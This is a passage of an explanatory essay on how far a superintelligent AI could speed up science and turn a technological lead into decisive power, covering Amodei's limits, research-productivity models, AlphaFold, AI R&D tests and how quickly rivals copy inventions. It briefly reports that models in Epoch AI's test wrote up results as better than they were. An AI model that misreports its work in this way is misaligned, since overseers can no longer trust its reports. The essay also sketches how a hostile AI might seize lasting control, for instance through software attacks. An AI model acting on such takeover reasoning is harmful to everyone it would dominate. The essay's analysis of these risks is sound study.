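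Grace had described how such a result could happen. Suppose several people can solve mathematical problems of difficulty 9, but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. Society as a whole can't solve a problem of difficulty 10 either, however many people try. The first AI to solve one would be only slightly better than the best person, but it would also have surpassed all of society.

This works best where progress depends on a few exceptional people. Mathematicians also build on one another's results, so a problem of difficulty 10 may become a 9 once somebody proves a useful intermediate step. A number theorist quoted in Quanta Magazine says the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

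None of this gives anyone power over anything yet. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, although he expects some of their ideas to have one eventually. He mentions a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a calculation engineers use constantly. Its running time grows almost as fast as the standard algorithm's, so on any realistic input it would save far less than one step in a billion.

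### What limits a clever scientist

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, considered how much a very intelligent AI could speed up science. He suggested measuring the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much more a project achieves with a little more intelligence and everything else unchanged. Extra pilots, for example, help an air force little once it has run out of planes.

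The AI Amodei had in mind is far above any one person in ability. His definition, which he repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology*, includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. He listed five things that could hold such a system back.

| Limit | Example | Possible way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals take days or years to grow | Experiments on cells instead of live animals |
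| Lack of data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them | Better instruments |
| Complexity | Chaotic systems, such as three bodies orbiting one another | Usually none |
| People | Laws, clinical trials and habits | Persuasion, or working where the rules differ |
| Laws of physics | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first, and expects AI to find ways around more of them over time. He predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.

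Simple arithmetic shows why the figure isn't much higher. Suppose a project spends a share s of its time waiting for experiments, and AI makes all the remaining work k times faster. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

If waiting takes up 10 percent of a project's time, even infinitely fast thinking can make the project only ten times faster. MIRI's nation of scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people would then make about two years of progress in ten weeks, rather than two thousand years. If waiting takes up half of the time, the project can become at most twice as fast.

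Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments needed, which the formula leaves out. A clinical trial needs many patients partly because most new drugs work only slightly better than the old ones. The number of patients required falls with the square of the improvement, so a drug that offers three times the improvement needs a ninth as many. According to a reply to *Machines of Loving Grace* on the website GreaterWrong, robots could do experiments at least ten times as fast as people, even if more exotic technology proves impossible.

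Scientists have also been slow to use what they already knew. Biologists had found the CRISPR system in bacteria by the late 1980s, but about 25 years passed before anyone turned it into a tool for editing genes. Charles Darwin drew on observations from the Galapagos Islands, but Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* points out that evidence of natural selection is everywhere and that many people before him could have made the connection. These cases suggest that a cleverer scientist could have got further without new data, but they can't show how many similar opportunities remain.

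### One genius or a million

Grace's example of the Manhattan Project suggests that one brilliant system would not change technology much. The project employed a hundred thousand people, and she says that someone who expects a system slightly smarter than one person to build better weapons than they did is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

That is convincing for a single system, but a company that has trained one can run many copies. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, the AI safety group Redwood Research guesses that a leading AI company whose research had been fully automated by AI could run 20,000 copies at a time. Each would be nearly as good as the best human researchers and work 50 times as fast. Together they would do the work of a million people, ten times the number who worked on the Manhattan Project.

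Redwood Research also guesses that a year of further research at that pace would increase the work done about 4,000-fold, and that each copy would be far above the human range. It gives about a 50% chance that, within another year, such systems could transform technology as much as atom-by-atom manufacturing would. All of these figures are speculative.

More copies don't remove the limits on experiments, and a million researchers may often duplicate one another's work. It is also uncertain whether each one would gain much from being cleverer. Redwood Research notes that the best AI researchers achieve much more than typical ones, which suggests that ability still makes a difference at the top of the human range. But the gains could shrink sharply just beyond that range, and studying people would not reveal whether they do.

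### Ideas that cost more each time

Even if AI supplies a huge number of researchers, discoveries may become harder to make. Nicholas Bloom, one of the economists who studied the Indian textile mills, examined this with three others in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They treated growth as the product of two numbers:

growth rate = progress per researcher × number of researchers

The number of researchers in the United States has risen enormously since the 1930s, but economic growth has not sped up. Progress per researcher has therefore fallen, by half about every 13 years according to Bloom and his co-authors. The computer chip industry came to need 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of components on a chip at the same pace.

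The amount of research needed for further progress depends heavily on the field. If technology improves by 1.8 percent a year, it doubles in about 39 years. Progress per researcher halves three times in that period, so the next doubling takes eight times as much research. Chips doubled about 21 times while the research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold, so each doubling took only about 15 percent more research than the one before. Chip design evidently had far more room left for improvement than the average industry.

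The figures for the whole economy also show what a sudden flood of AI researchers might do. Suppose their number rises m-fold and then stays constant. After t years, the level of technology, starting from 1, would be

(1 + 3 × 0.018 × m × t)^(1/3)

With a thousand times as many researchers, the first year brings about 74 years' worth of progress at the old pace, and the next nine together bring only about 42 more. This is very close to the short golden age of science that Grace imagined.

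The formula probably overstates the early burst, because it leaves out the time needed to run experiments and put discoveries to use. If duplicated work made a thousand times as many researchers only as useful as 32 times as many, the first year would bring about 18 years' worth of progress, and the next nine years together would bring about 35 more. But the slowdown would come later if AI used its discoveries to build more computers and run more copies of itself.

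Even the slower burst could matter in a conflict, because a country 18 years ahead of its rivals in every technology would have a large advantage, however slowly it advanced afterwards.

### Proteins

AI has produced large, measurable gains in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. A protein is a long chain that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Every two years, teams in a contest called CASP try to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published.

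Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 CASP contest for predicting protein structures. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that its typical error was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8 ångströms. Experts had worked on this problem for about fifty years, and their methods still left a lot of room for improvement.

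Predictions now have much less room to improve, at least for simple proteins. Once a prediction is about as accurate as a laboratory measurement, nobody can tell whether another method is better.

AlphaFold 2 fits Amodei's list in two ways. It needed data, and learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades. It also saved scientists many experiments, but a drug developer who knows a protein's shape still has to find a molecule that acts on it, make that molecule, and test it on people.

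The Innovation Growth Lab found that laboratories that used AlphaFold 2 published over 40 percent more new experimental structures. This is far less than a tenfold gain, and some of it may reflect which laboratories chose to use the program.

### Tests of open-ended research

Research on AI itself combines mathematics and programming, where AI is strong, with slow and expensive experiments. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a better way of training AI. Its *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* compares the models' results with those of a recent human method that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were.

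Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested AI agents on two research questions that people had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers rejected both results.

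These failures can't show that AI research has a low ceiling, because people had already done better on the same tasks. If the ceiling were low, the best people and the best machines would be stuck at about the same level, and improving the machines wouldn't raise it. Epoch AI and Kirgis found a weakness in the models of mid-2026, on one task and two questions.

The weakness may last, though. Clifford Sosin, quoted in Noahpinion, argues that a clever reasoner can fill in the gaps between known facts but can't produce new facts. He thinks the gaps are easy to fill and the answers easy to check in mathematics and programming, but that progress in most other areas depends on gathering new facts from the real world. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, likewise thinks AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a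 wedding.

Yudkowsky expects the methods that worked on mathematics to work on anything people can definitely test, including ways of improving AI. Research tasks differ mainly in how long a test takes and what it costs. A computer can check a short proof in seconds, and the proof checker Lean would have rejected a write-up that claimed too much. A new training method takes a large computer hours or weeks to test, and luck can make a bad one look good. A drug trial takes years. If checking is the main obstacle, AI should improve first where tests are quick and cheap, and much later in medicine.

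It is also unclear how much a brilliant AI researcher would gain from each test. Second Thoughts suggests that superhuman AI might speed up AI research only threefold if progress comes mostly from many small steps that each need the results of the one before, or a thousandfold if people routinely overlook breakthroughs that existing results point to. Epoch AI's test offers a little evidence for the first possibility, since the models had the budget to run experiments and still missed a method that people had found. But models that are weaker than people at a task can't reveal what people overlook.

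### From a discovery to a decisive edge

If AI got far ahead in technology, a low ceiling on strategic skill would matter much less. An army with much better weapons may not need a brilliant plan, as the tank battle of 1991 suggests, and a company that can make batteries at half the usual cost doesn't need an exceptional chief executive.

Technology can also overcome luck in a single contest. In the earlier model of skill and luck, a side with a 57 percent chance of winning needs an advantage about 13 times as large to have a 99 percent chance. A weapon the other side can't counter might provide that, but better planning is unlikely to if human planners are already close to the best possible.

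An invention has to be tested and manufactured before it can be used. More than four fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to the two sites that produced uranium and plutonium, and only a small part went to the laboratory that designed the bombs. Two years after the war, the United States still had only about a dozen bombs. A cleverer design team would have helped, but it would still have needed the factories.

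Testing can also give a secret away. In 1949 American aircraft detected fallout from the first Soviet nuclear test within days.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb only four years after the United States did, and spies had helped it catch up. During those four years, the United States was the only country with the most powerful weapon in history, but it didn't gain control of the world. It had few bombs and didn't attempt such a conquest, so this is weak evidence about what a more determined owner could have done. It does show that even a very large technical lead can end within a few years.

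Ideas can spread much faster than bombs. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, needed less than six weeks to turn a rival's published idea into a greater achievement, the Riemann proof. Alpöge's timeline of the proof starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. An AI that kept its discoveries secret would stop rivals from building on them, but most companies want to sell what their systems produce. Grace therefore expects most of AI's intellectual work to add to shared technology rather than to a private stock.

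In business, too, copying limits what innovators earn. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2 percent of the value they created. Nearly all the rest went to customers through lower prices and better products. At that rate, an AI that invented something worth $100 billion would earn about $2 billion, which could buy a lot of computers but would be too little to control an economy.

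Manufacturing methods are often harder to copy than ideas. The German company Zeiss makes extremely smooth mirrors for chipmaking machines. If one of these mirrors were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. According to Noahpinion, nobody at Zeiss could write down how to make them, because the method consists of countless small tricks that different employees know. Chinese companies spent forty years learning similar tricks for refining rare earths, a group of metals that electronics makers need.

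The need for such knowledge would hold back a hostile AI that had read everything on the internet but never run a factory, as well as rivals who tried to copy an AI that had learned it. Noahpinion suggests that AI could learn these methods quickly from cameras and sensors on workers and machines, then test many small improvements. That would also shorten the delay for whichever side was behind.

The size of a side's lead depends on how fast it invents compared with how fast its rivals copy. Suppose rivals need 12 months to copy a new weapon after they first see it. A side that fields a better weapon every three months stays about four generations ahead. A side that takes 18 months between new weapons has the better one for a year, then fights on equal terms for six months. In Ukraine, both armies copy each other within months, so neither can keep a lead for long. An AI would need to speed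 up the whole cycle, including the factories, to keep a much longer lead.

The defenders would probably have AI scientists of their own, so the attacker's advantage would depend on how far its systems were ahead of theirs rather than ahead of people. If new ideas get harder to find as quickly as they have in the economy as a whole, a side with twice as many equally good researchers would end up only about 26 percent ahead in technology, because doubling the research multiplies the level of technology by the cube root of two. The same advantage in researchers would produce a much larger gap in a field like chip design, where each advance makes the next only slightly harder.

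Software avoids many of these delays. A new way of breaking into computers needs no factory. An attacker can test it privately on copies of the target's programs, then use it worldwide in a day. Defenders can often repair the flaw within days of noticing the attack, so an attacker who wanted lasting control would have to gain it before the repair or keep finding new flaws.
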